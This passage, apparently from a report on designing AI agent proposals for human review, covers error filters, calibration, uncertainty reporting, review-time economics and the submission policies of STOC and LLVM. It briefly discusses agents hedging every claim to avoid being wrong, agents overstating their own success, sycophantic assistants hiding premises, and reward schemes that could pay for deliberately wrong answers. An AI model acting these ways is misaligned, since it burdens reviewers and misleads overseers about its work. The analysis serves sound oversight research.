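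Suppose a share *p* of the candidates is right, and the filter rejects a share *w* of the wrong ones and a share *v* of the right ones. For each right solution that gets through, the expert then has to read this many candidates:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) / (*p*(1 − *v*))

On a set of competition problems, with the limit on rejecting correct solutions set at 5%, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of the wrong ones. A simpler method, in which a model judges each solution 16 times and the votes decide, rejected 38.4%. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 candidates are correct, an expert would read about 16 candidates per correct solution with OSVerify and 33 with voting, compared with 50 without a filter.

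OSVerify separates looking for errors from confirming them, on the reasoning that confirming an error in a known place is easier than finding one. One model divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. Another takes one suspected error at a time and judges it 16 separate times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the solution wrong. The filter rejects the solution if any single error gets enough votes for "serious".

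Across three sets of mathematical problems, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions that an expert would have to read by an average of 46% compared with voting, and by 57% after further training of the model that confirms errors. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for each result using the same solutions on which they measured it, which probably makes the reductions look larger than they are. In a separate check, they set the cut-off using 100 other correct solutions, and OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones. Because the test included only 50 correct solutions, the true rate at which OSVerify rejects correct solutions could be well above the 5% limit.

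Passing the filter is weak evidence that a solution is right. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 309 would pass and only 19 of those would be right. OSVerify's verdict is also a model's judgment, unlike a test result or a Lean proof. Its objections are more useful to a reviewer than its verdict because each one points to a particular step. With a stronger model, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics papers the team examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

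The right limit depends on how much it matters to lose a good candidate. A mathematician may never get a second proof of a hard conjecture, so even 5% could be too high. If a filter wrongly rejects the removal of a duplicate function, the duplicate stays in the program, and the agent can propose a different removal tomorrow. A team with little time for review could reasonably let the filter reject a third of the good proposals of this kind if that kept out nearly all the bad ones.

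### Work without a runnable check

Nobody can write a test that confirms a product design is attractive or a company strategy is wise. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. This may be partly because an agent with a check can clearly see when it has failed and keep trying until it passes.

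Exploratory research is also hard because the goal can change as the work goes on. A promising approach may look worse before it looks better, and the approaches the agent abandoned can matter as much as the one it followed. If an early finding is wrong, everything the agent builds on it may be wrong too, even when each later calculation is correct.

A proposal can still separate the parts that software can check from those it can't. Suppose the company behind the billing program asks whether to sell it in Japan. Prices in yen have no decimal places, so an agent can supply an input that makes `format_price` print "¥500.00". The reviewer can confirm that fault in a second, but no program can confirm that enough Japanese companies would buy the product.

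For that question, the agent can make a smaller proposal to gather more evidence. It might suggest offering a trial to twenty Japanese companies and dropping the plan if fewer than three accept. The reviewer then has to decide whether the trial is worth its cost and whether three is a sensible threshold, which is easier than judging the whole strategy. For a design, the agent could prepare two versions and propose showing both to a few customers. In research, it could report an experiment's measurements separately from its interpretation of them, and propose only the next experiment. Ordinary software can use the trace to add a list of the experiments that the agent ran and dropped, so the researcher doesn't depend on the agent to mention them.

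Some decisions can't wait for a trial, and a trial may test an easier question than the one that matters. For example, twenty companies might accept a free trial of a product but never pay for it. Claims that software can check may also distract reviewers from the ones it can't. A proposal to enter the Japanese market could contain twelve confirmed claims about tax rates and invoice formats and one unsupported claim about demand, and the decision would depend almost entirely on the claim about demand. The form should put that claim first and mark it as unchecked by software.

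## Stating what is uncertain

A claim that software hasn't checked may be nearly certain or little better than a guess, and the reviewer needs to know which. A line such as "some uncertainty remains" is no help, because it doesn't tell the reviewer what to do. In the proposal to remove `price_to_text`, four different things could be in doubt:

| What is in doubt | Example | What would settle it |
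|---|---|---|
| Whether a claim is true | The two functions may round €0.125 differently | Running both on such amounts |
| Whether the evidence is complete | The agent searched only the billing program, and other programs may borrow the copy | Searching the other programs |
| Whether the agent understood the request | By "duplicate" the team may have meant copied code, not functions that two people wrote separately | Asking the team |
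| Which assumptions the agent made | Invoices and tax forms will keep following the same rounding rule | Asking whoever is responsible for the tax forms |

The original proposal had entries for doubts about truth and missing evidence, but none for doubts about the request or the assumptions. An agent could have proved all three claims and still proposed a change that nobody wanted. Adding an entry for assumptions only partly solves this, because an agent can't list an assumption it didn't notice making. A specific question on the form, such as why someone might have kept both functions, is more likely to reveal one.

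A single confidence figure doesn't show which of these needs attention. If the agent reports 80%, the reviewer can't tell whether to run a test, search another program or ask a colleague what the request meant. Averaging can also overstate the chance that every claim is true. Three independent claims with probabilities of 99%, 99% and 60% average 86%, but the chance that all three are true is 59%. Programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) generally disliked seeing one uncertainty display for a whole piece of suggested code, and some asked for a score for each line or block.

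In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested agents that reported doubt about the request separately from confidence in their next action. The agents worked in a simulated shop and household, and half of the requests lacked a detail, as in "put a mug somewhere". At each step, the agent stated its confidence in its next action and rated how incomplete the request was on a scale from 0 to 1. If it rated incompleteness at 0.5 or above, it had to ask for clarification. On the household tasks, this raised the average F1 score by 73% over agents that reported a single figure. The F1 score combines the share of incomplete requests that the agents questioned with the share of their questions that were warranted.

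The agents still missed many gaps. GPT-5.1 questioned 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 11% of the incomplete shopping requests. Across all tasks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that some agents spent so much reasoning on whether the request was clear that they neglected the task.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. Of the claims it states at 90%, about 90% should be true. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

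Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of claims, *p* is the probability stated for each, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better, and stating 50% every time gives 0.25.

Suppose an agent states 20 claims at 90%, and 15 are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 4.2 and an average score of 0.21. If the agent had stated 75%, each true claim would have added 0.0625 and each false one 0.5625, for a score of 0.1875, the lowest that any single figure could give. If the real chance is *p* and the agent states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* = *p*. An agent therefore cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating, and statisticians call such a score proper.

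Stating 75% for all 20 claims is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the reviewer find the five false ones. A better agent might state ten claims at 90%, of which nine are true, and ten at 60%, of which six are true. This is also perfectly calibrated, but the score falls to 0.165 and the reviewer knows to check the ten 60% claims first, which include four of the five errors.

Researchers often measure these two qualities separately. Expected calibration error groups claims by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of claims that are true. In the example with 20 claims at 90%, it is 0.15. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A good AUROC is enough for sorting a queue, but a team that wants to act on the percentages also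 needs good calibration.

### Where the probabilities come from

The easiest method is to ask the model for a probability. This takes almost no extra computation and works with models whose internals are private. But *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that a model can give the same answer several times with a different confidence each time.

Another method is to run the agent ten times on the same question, group the answers by meaning and count the largest group. If eight runs agree, the estimate is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute, and all ten runs can make the same mistake. For example, if every run relies on the same text search, all ten will miss the same calls to `price_to_text`.

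*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on two models. On BrowseComp, a set of web questions with hard-to-find answers, the confidence stated at the end of a run had an AUROC of 0.90 for one model and 0.92 for the other, while the best method of comparing eight runs reached 0.86 and 0.84. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, comparing runs worked better for both models. Asking a model for its confidence takes much less compute than comparing runs.

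Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. In ordinary training on questions with known answers, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a guess costs nothing and the model learns to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = *o* − (*q* − *o*)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so a model doesn't gain by choosing answers that are sure to be wrong and saying so.

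Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, and both for another third. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). The average error on six other sets of questions was also clearly lower (0.21, compared with 0.46), but a team that gives such a model a new kind of task can't assume that its confidence percentages will still be accurate.

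The choice of penalty matters because some penalties can reward deliberately wrong answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score to train a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. If the same penalty also affected which answer the model chose, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, while an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average.

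An agent's outcome is known only after many steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state at every step how likely it was to complete a household task. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned mainly which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This weakness matters for a narrow agent, because a reviewer who gets a similar proposal every day needs to know which attempt went wrong.

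### How well agents predict their own success

Without such training, agents have been badly overconfident on long programming tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes across several files. For each finished change, another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column gives the Brier score for simply stating the model's actual success rate every time:

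| Model | Average prediction | Actual success | Brier score | Score for stating the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Stating 50% every time would also have beaten all three. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate improved the scores to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. In one case, an agent gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of success. When told to find problems, it noticed that later code would still leave out the new field and lowered its estimate to 25%, and the change did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad changes about equally, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had much the same effect.

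*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. On multi-step programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than others. Experience of failure helped only partly. In a simulated series of paid jobs, chosen so that a model could do half of them, every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after seeing its earlier results.

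Agents' confidence predicted their success better in web research. Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.85 for confidence stated at the end, while the agents in the SWE-bench Pro study scored only 0.51 to 0.58 when they reviewed finished changes. This may be because an agent that finds a person who meets every condition in a question has good evidence that it succeeded, while a change to a program can look right and still fail a test that the agent hasn't seen. Halfway through the research tasks, no measure of uncertainty had an AUROC above 0.60, largely because the agents often abandoned one line of search for another. A stated probability should therefore describe the finished proposal and not carry over from an earlier step.

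Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June overestimated their accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points, but GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points. However, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too optimistic when it predicted which of 100 mathematical conjectures it could resolve, although its ranking of them was useful. Calibration on a short task is evidently a poor guide to calibration on a long one, so a team has to measure it on the agent's actual work.

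Clear instructions may improve calibration. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks that involved choosing and running specialist software. Agents that received more information about the task were more successful and better calibrated. This is a reason to prefer narrow tasks that a team can describe in detail.

### Setting a threshold and declining to answer

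A team doesn't have to take the percentages literally. It can treat them as scores and use past claims to find out how high a score needs to be. Conformal methods do this in a way that allows a statistical guarantee. In outline, the team:

1. collects past claims that people have checked, and keeps them separate from any used to build the scoring system;
2. records the score that each claim received;
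3. finds the lowest threshold at which the share of false claims among those that pass stays below a chosen rate, with a margin for luck;
4. applies that threshold to new claims.

The margin between the observed error rate and the guaranteed limit can be large. A team that checks 100 passing claims can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of passing claims are false only if it finds no more than four false ones. The guarantee also assumes that new claims resemble the old ones, so the team has to repeat the check when it changes the model or moves the agent to another project.

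When a proposal contains several claims, the chance that at least one is false can be higher than the limit set for each claim. If each of three claims has at most a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. *CGRiC* sets a limit for each claim and combines the limits using a map of how the claims depend on each other.

When a claim falls below the threshold, the agent can decline to make it, or submit nothing and report why, as GitHub's output for missing data allows. Declining does little harm in a daily chore, but it does more when the rest of the answer was useful or the decision can't wait.

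### Making a claim less precise

Evidence often supports only part of a claim. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that states the place and year an agreement was signed, although the evidence confirms only that it was signed in Geneva. Deleting the whole sentence would lose the place, so the paper's method, compositional selective specificity, deletes only the year.

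A program splits a finished draft into claims and writes a vaguer version of each. A scoring system then rates how well the evidence supports both versions, combining a language model's judgment with simpler comparisons of words and names. If the original passes its threshold, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program replaces it with the vaguer version if that version passes its own threshold. If neither passes, the program removes the claim.

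Huang and colleagues tested this on answers that GPT-5.4 wrote to 2,280 questions calling for long factual answers. They scored each claim 1 if it stayed precise and the evidence supported it, 0.6 if it was vaguer and supported, 0 if the program deleted it and −1 if it stayed without support. The last column gives the average:

| Method | Claims kept | Share of those supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
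| Leave the draft unchanged | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold each whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Keep or delete each claim | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Selective specificity, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Selective specificity, thresholds set on held-out claims | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

The version with thresholds set on held-out claims cut unsupported claims from about 900 to about 150. It scored only slightly higher than only deleting claims, probably because it deleted 620 claims and made just 260 or so vaguer, according to the published totals. The version with fixed thresholds made about 2,100 claims vaguer, which gave it the highest share of supported claims but lost a lot of detail. Most of the benefit over withholding whole answers therefore came from judging each claim separately, and the vaguer wording added a little.

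The thresholds had to keep the estimated share of unsupported claims below 10%. But the researchers used the same held-out claims to compare many pairs of thresholds, so they don't present the 10% limit as a full conformal guarantee. An earlier method, *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), reports such guarantees for answers it makes less precise.

In the proposal about the duplicated function, "both functions give the same results" could become "both functions gave the same results for 500 past invoice amounts", and "nothing else uses the copy" could become "nothing else in the billing program mentions the copy by name". These versions show the reviewer what the evidence covers. The program should be able to remove details from a claim but not restrictions. For example, the claim about the pump's safety certificate would be misleading without the words "for indoor use".

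### When hedging is the safe choice

An agent that hedges every claim is almost never wrong, but it leaves all the checking to the reviewer. For example, it can write that two functions "may" be equivalent and that other uses "cannot be ruled out". Measuring accuracy alone would reward this. So would measuring calibration alone, because an agent can be perfectly calibrated by giving every claim the same probability, equal to the fraction of claims that are true.

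The remedy is to score how much the agent tells the reviewer as well as whether it is right. Under the scoring used by Huang and colleagues, an agent that made every claim vague could average at most 0.6, and one that deleted everything would get 0. If the evidence supports the precise version of a claim with probability *a* and the vaguer one with probability *b*, their expected scores are 2*a* − 1 and 1.6*b* − 1. The precise version therefore has the higher expected score when *a* > 0.8*b*. If the vaguer version is certain to be supported, the agent should choose the precise one only when it is more than 80% sure of the precise one.

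That cut-off depends on the chosen numbers. For a safety certificate, an unsupported claim might do ten times as much harm as a supported one does good. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the cut-off rises to about 96%. The score also doesn't measure whether a claim matters, so an agent could raise its average with precise, well-supported facts that are irrelevant to the decision. A team can prevent this by specifying in the form which claims a proposal must contain.

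### How readers respond to stated confidence

Even accurate probabilities are useful only if reviewers respond to them sensibly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people judge how likely answers from older models were to be right. People who read the models' usual explanations trusted the answers too much, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more accurate.

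*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people differ widely in what they take words such as "very confident" to mean, but that many find numerical displays hard to interpret and act on.

Showing uncertainty for each part of an answer can make people agree with the answer more or check it less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty, while others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. In every group, 62% to 66% of final answers were right, with no significant difference between groups. When uncertainty was shown for each word, people agreed with the AI in 73% of cases instead of 67%. When it was shown for each reasoning step, they searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, and opened fewer of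 the links in the answers.

A proposal that gives a probability for each claim most closely resembles the display for each reasoning step, so it might discourage reviewers from opening the evidence. However, the participants did not work in medicine, and the displayed figures were too unreliable to help much. Reviewers who know the subject and see more reliable figures might behave differently.

Findings on hedging phrases are mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes studies in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" led people to check more and follow fewer wrong suggestions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. If people reject right and wrong answers alike, hedging has only made them more suspicious. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026),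 the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

An agent's track record may help reviewers more than its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites evidence that people's decisions to accept an AI's answer depend more on the accuracy they have observed than on the confidence it states. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether measured reliability helps people more than an agent's own statements. The form could report, for example, that 36 of the agent's last 40 removals had caused no trouble after three months. Software can add that line without asking the agent, but someone has to find out what happened after each removal.

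### Contesting premises before conclusions

Probabilities are least useful when the doubt concerns an assumption behind the whole proposal. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) argues that when goals are disputed, feedback is slow and decisions are hard to reverse, people should contest the premises of a recommendation before they debate its conclusion. People can miss the key premise of a fluent recommendation, and an assistant that tends to agree with its user won't bring it up. The outcome arrives too late to correct the decision, so people have to judge the reasoning in advance.

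In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants a student to understand Newton's third law and asks an AI assistant for practice exercises. The student gets 85% of them right, but can't explain the law or apply it to swimming. More exercises won't help, because the mistake is in assuming that a high score shows understanding. Jain would have the assistant present only that assumption and a short test that could settle it, such as asking the student to explain the law and solve an unfamiliar problem.

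The proposed system classes each premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected. Software blocks an important action until the person has committed to every premise it depends on, or has overridden the block and accepted a record of the risk. A disputed goal needs to be restated, a disputed cause needs to be investigated, and a dispute over the standard of evidence needs an agreement on what would count. To limit the work, the system shows only premises that could change the decision.

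Stating an uncertain premise is useful for a narrow agent because many of its proposals often rest on the same one. A duplicate finder, for example, assumes that any two functions with the same results should be merged. If the team discusses this premise once and decides that invoices and tax forms should keep separate functions, the agent can skip every such pair. Without that discussion, a reviewer might have to reject the same mistake repeatedly, or might accept it by oversight.

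Jain's essay is a position paper, and its predictions, including faster decisions of equal quality, are untested. Settling premises takes time, and for a fourteen-line change that is easy to undo, the discussion could take more effort than fixing a mistake. The system also can't block an action because of a premise that nobody has written down. If neither the agent nor the team has thought of the tax forms, the software will allow the deletion once every listed premise is committed.

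## How much review time the design saves

The simple break-even rule, that a review must take less time than the manual work it saves on average, leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. A reviewer may reject a sound proposal or accept a faulty one. With both included, the net time saved per proposal is:

*p*(1 − *q*)*w* − *r* − (1 − *p*)*mL*

This takes the manual work that sound, accepted proposals replace, then subtracts the review time and the time lost to accepted faults.

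| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of proposals that are sound | 0.79 |
| *q* | Share of sound proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects | 0.05 |
| *w* | Manual work that a sound, accepted proposal replaces | 60 minutes |
| *r* | Review time per proposal | 10 minutes |
| *m* | Miss rate, the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer accepts | 0.4 |
| *L* | Time lost to an accepted fault | 90 minutes |

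With these values, each proposal saves about 27 minutes (45.0 − 10 − 7.6). The values are illustrative, and the first one is generous. It is the 79% merge rate of GitHub's three narrow agents, but maintainers merge some faulty changes and close some sound ones. If *q* and *m* are right, only 71% of the proposals were sound, and the saving falls to 20 minutes.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

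| Change | Time saved per proposal |
|---|---|
| None | 27 minutes |
| The reviewer misses one fault in ten (*m* = 0.1) | 33 minutes |
| The reviewer rejects a fifth of the sound proposals (*q* = 0.2) | 20 minutes |
| Review takes 30 minutes (*r* = 30) | 7 minutes |
| Only half of the proposals are sound (*p* = 0.5) | Less than 1 minute |
| The job takes 20 minutes by hand (*w* = 20) | −3 minutes |
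| An accepted fault costs ten hours (*L* = 600) | −15 minutes |

In the last two cases, doing the job by hand is quicker. If only one input changes from its original value, the design stops saving time when the job takes less than 23 minutes by hand, review takes more than 37 minutes, or an accepted fault wastes more than about seven hours.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls the last of these limits the break-even defect cost, and recommends reporting it instead of assuming a cost per fault. A wrong figure in a board memo does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide, and readers know how much a fault would matter in their own work. Lijo also subtracts the faults that people make when they work without AI. The formula above omits these faults, so it understates the benefit of an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces.

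*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, makes a similar calculation for longer jobs, using tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. It estimates the time saved when an expert lets a model try, reviews the result, asks again if it isn't good enough, and does the job by hand if the model keeps failing. As Lijo points out, OpenAI's announcement said that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the paper's estimate for GPT-5 is a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times once review and redoing are included. That saves between 11% and 28% of the expert's time. Lijo calculates that review alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but this limit will rise only if review gets quicker.

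### What each part of the design changes

A narrow task raises *p* because the agent can skip doubtful cases, and it lowers *r* because the reviewer already knows the question. Machine checks also raise *p* by removing faulty candidates before a person sees them. Evidence links should lower both *r* and *m*. A specific statement of uncertainty can lower *m* by directing the reviewer to the weakest claim. Needless hedging raises *r*, or raises *q* if the reviewer starts rejecting sound work.

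The effect of small size is harder to judge because it lowers *w* as well as *r*. Suppose every review takes four minutes to open the proposal and recall the context, plus one minute for every ten minutes of work replaced. The 60-minute job then takes ten minutes to review and saves 27 minutes, as before. If the agent splits it into two independent halves, the total saving rises to 33 minutes, because the reviewer can keep a sound half when the other is faulty. If it splits the job into six parts, the saving falls to 23 minutes, because the reviewer spends the four minutes six times. These figures assume that the whole is sound only if every part is, and that a fault in a part loses proportionally less time. The best size depends on the real figures, but below some size, splitting wastes time.

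The formula also treats *r* and *m* as separate, although a reviewer who spends less time usually misses more. Lijo borrows a rule from the theory of searching for lost objects. If a fault is present, the chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it after *r* minutes is e^(−*r*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Missing 40% after ten minutes implies a κ of about 10.9 minutes. The review time that saves the most is then:

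*r* = κ ln((1 − *p*)*L* / κ)

| Share of proposals that are faulty | Cost of an accepted fault | Average time to find a fault | Best review time | Accepted faults per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 90 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 |
| 21% | 600 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.8 |
| 5% | 600 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.8 |
| 5% | 600 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.9 |

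When an accepted fault wastes ten hours, a 27-minute review turns the earlier loss of 15 minutes into a saving of 7. A better agent shortens the review but doesn't reduce the number of accepted faults, because the reviewer sensibly checks less. Lijo concludes that this holds until models are so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. Evidence that halves the time needed to find a fault also halves the number that get through. This is probably the best argument for working on evidence as well as on a more accurate agent, although it depends on the reviewer knowing the fault rate and on continued checking finding the faults, which it won't if the proposal omits the relevant facts.

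A reviewer who overestimates an agent's reliability will finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing short financial briefs that another model had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. Wrong figures then got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Measured by review time alone, this would have looked like an improvement. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave.

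### When proposals arrive faster than people can judge them

An agent saves time only on proposals that someone reviews. A reviewer who has two hours a day and spends ten minutes on each proposal can decide on twelve a day. If every proposal were sound, each would save 47 minutes instead of 27, but the reviewer would still get through only twelve. Better proposals shorten the queue only if they are quicker to review or if fewer have to be redone and reviewed again.

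Delays grow well before the number of arriving proposals reaches review capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with proposals arriving at random and review times varying, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals) days. If reviewers can handle twelve proposals a day, the average is half a day when ten arrive daily, a full day when eleven arrive and two days at 11.5. At twelve or more, the delay grows without limit, and the evidence in the waiting proposals goes out of date.

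When the queue is full, the reviewer should start with the proposals that save the most time per minute of review. The 60-minute job saves about 37 minutes before counting its ten-minute review, or 3.7 minutes per minute of review. A 20-minute job that takes two minutes to review, and whose faults take up 30 minutes, saves 6.2. But if quick jobs keep arriving, the reviewer never reaches the larger one, so a team may want to reserve part of the day for it.

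Reviewers can also clear a queue by skimming it or by not reviewing at all. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how coding agents affect review. Many of the practitioners who wrote these posts believed that a heavier load makes reviews shallower. One wrote that an engineer with 200 agent pull requests in a work cycle of a few weeks is "skimming, not reading". According to the theory, shallow reviews also leave reviewers understanding less of the code, which makes their later reviews worse. The evidence is opinion, some of it from companies that sell review tools, and the researchers present the theory as something to test.

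Agarwal and colleagues' measurements of GitHub activity are more encouraging. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human ones. If that developer counts as the author, independent review of agents' work is less common than the 14% figure suggests. Agarwal and colleagues warn that choices such as who counts as the author can reverse the direction of their results, and that another study found individual reviewers becoming less careful over time.

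### Limits on submissions

The most direct way to save review time is to take in fewer proposals. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of its last two editions. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee expects 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, because AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee has 99 members to judge them, so it limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. The call for papers sets the video's length at 20 to 30 minutes.

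STOC's list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number. A limit per author doesn't limit the total, just as a limit of one pull request per run doesn't limit how many thirty agents submit together. The doubling doesn't show that the rules failed, because the number might have been higher without them. The machine-learning conference ICLR allows most authors 20 papers for 2027 but newcomers only one. According to the STOC committee, ICLR's submissions tripled to 60,000.

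The limit also affects people who aren't causing the problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that students may lose a place because their adviser has already used all five. The video adds work to each submission, and it's hard to record one without understanding the paper. Fortnow worries that the video will disadvantage non-native English speakers.

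LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, limits submissions by their value instead of their number. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to an increase in AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025. Under the policy's main rule, a contribution has to benefit LLVM enough to justify the hours that maintainers put into reviewing it. Maintainers can label a pull request that fails this test as "extractive" and ask its author to make it smaller, simpler or more useful. Contributors may use AI, but they must read and review everything it writes before asking anyone else to, and they must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM cites a contribution that came with a machine-checked proof as a good example.

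The rule shows that the person who saves an hour may not be the one who spends ten minutes on review. The time-saving formula hides this because it adds up everyone's time. A contributor can save time on every proposal even if each one takes the maintainers more time than it saves them.

LLVM bans agents that act in the project without human approval, but it allows one exception for an agent that repairs a set of build files (instructions for compiling the software). Google relies on these files, which other LLVM contributors don't have to keep working, and its engineers were repairing them by hand several times a day. They proposed the agent in *AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*. It can edit files in only one directory, rebuilds the software to check each repair, and stops after repeated failures. A person reviews and merges each pull request. In a trial on six weeks of past breakages, the agent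 repaired about 85%, and more than 80% of its repairs were identical to the ones people had made.

Some LLVM developers objected that the bot would burden the community with reviewing machine-written changes. Its proposers replied that people at Google already did about 85% of the reviews in this area. The LLVM Project Council approved the bot because human reviewers still check its work and accept responsibility for it, but added that the decision sets no precedent. The bot has almost every feature of a small-proposal agent. The deciding factor seems to have been that the people who would review its work were the ones it would save from doing the job by hand.

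### Predicting which proposals take the most effort

A team could also sort its queue before anyone opens a proposal. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 33,707 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset to build a "circuit breaker" that predicts which ones will need the most review effort. They defined these as the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. The predictions use details available when a pull request opens, such as its size and the types of file it changes.

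The program had an AUROC of 0.96 on pull requests later than the ones it learned from, which means it scores a random high-effort pull request above a random lower-effort one 96% of the time. A team that checked only the 20% with the highest scores would find 69% of the high-effort ones. If 200 out of 1,000 pull requests were high-effort, the program would flag 138 of them and miss the other 62, and it would also flag 62 lower-effort ones.

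Most of this ability comes from size, which alone reached an AUC of 0.93. The full version fell to about 0.83 and size alone to 0.65 on repositories the program hadn't seen, so a new team should expect the lower figures. Many cases are also easy, since maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute, leaving little time for comments. The program tended to miss small changes that looked safe but stalled when a reviewer gave feedback the agent couldn't handle.

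Comments are also a poor measure of effort, because someone who studies a change for an hour and approves it without commenting is counted as having done almost nothing. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that come without a plan. But a proposal that takes a lot of effort to review may also be the most valuable in the queue, so the score is better used to decide who reviews a proposal, and when, than to reject it.

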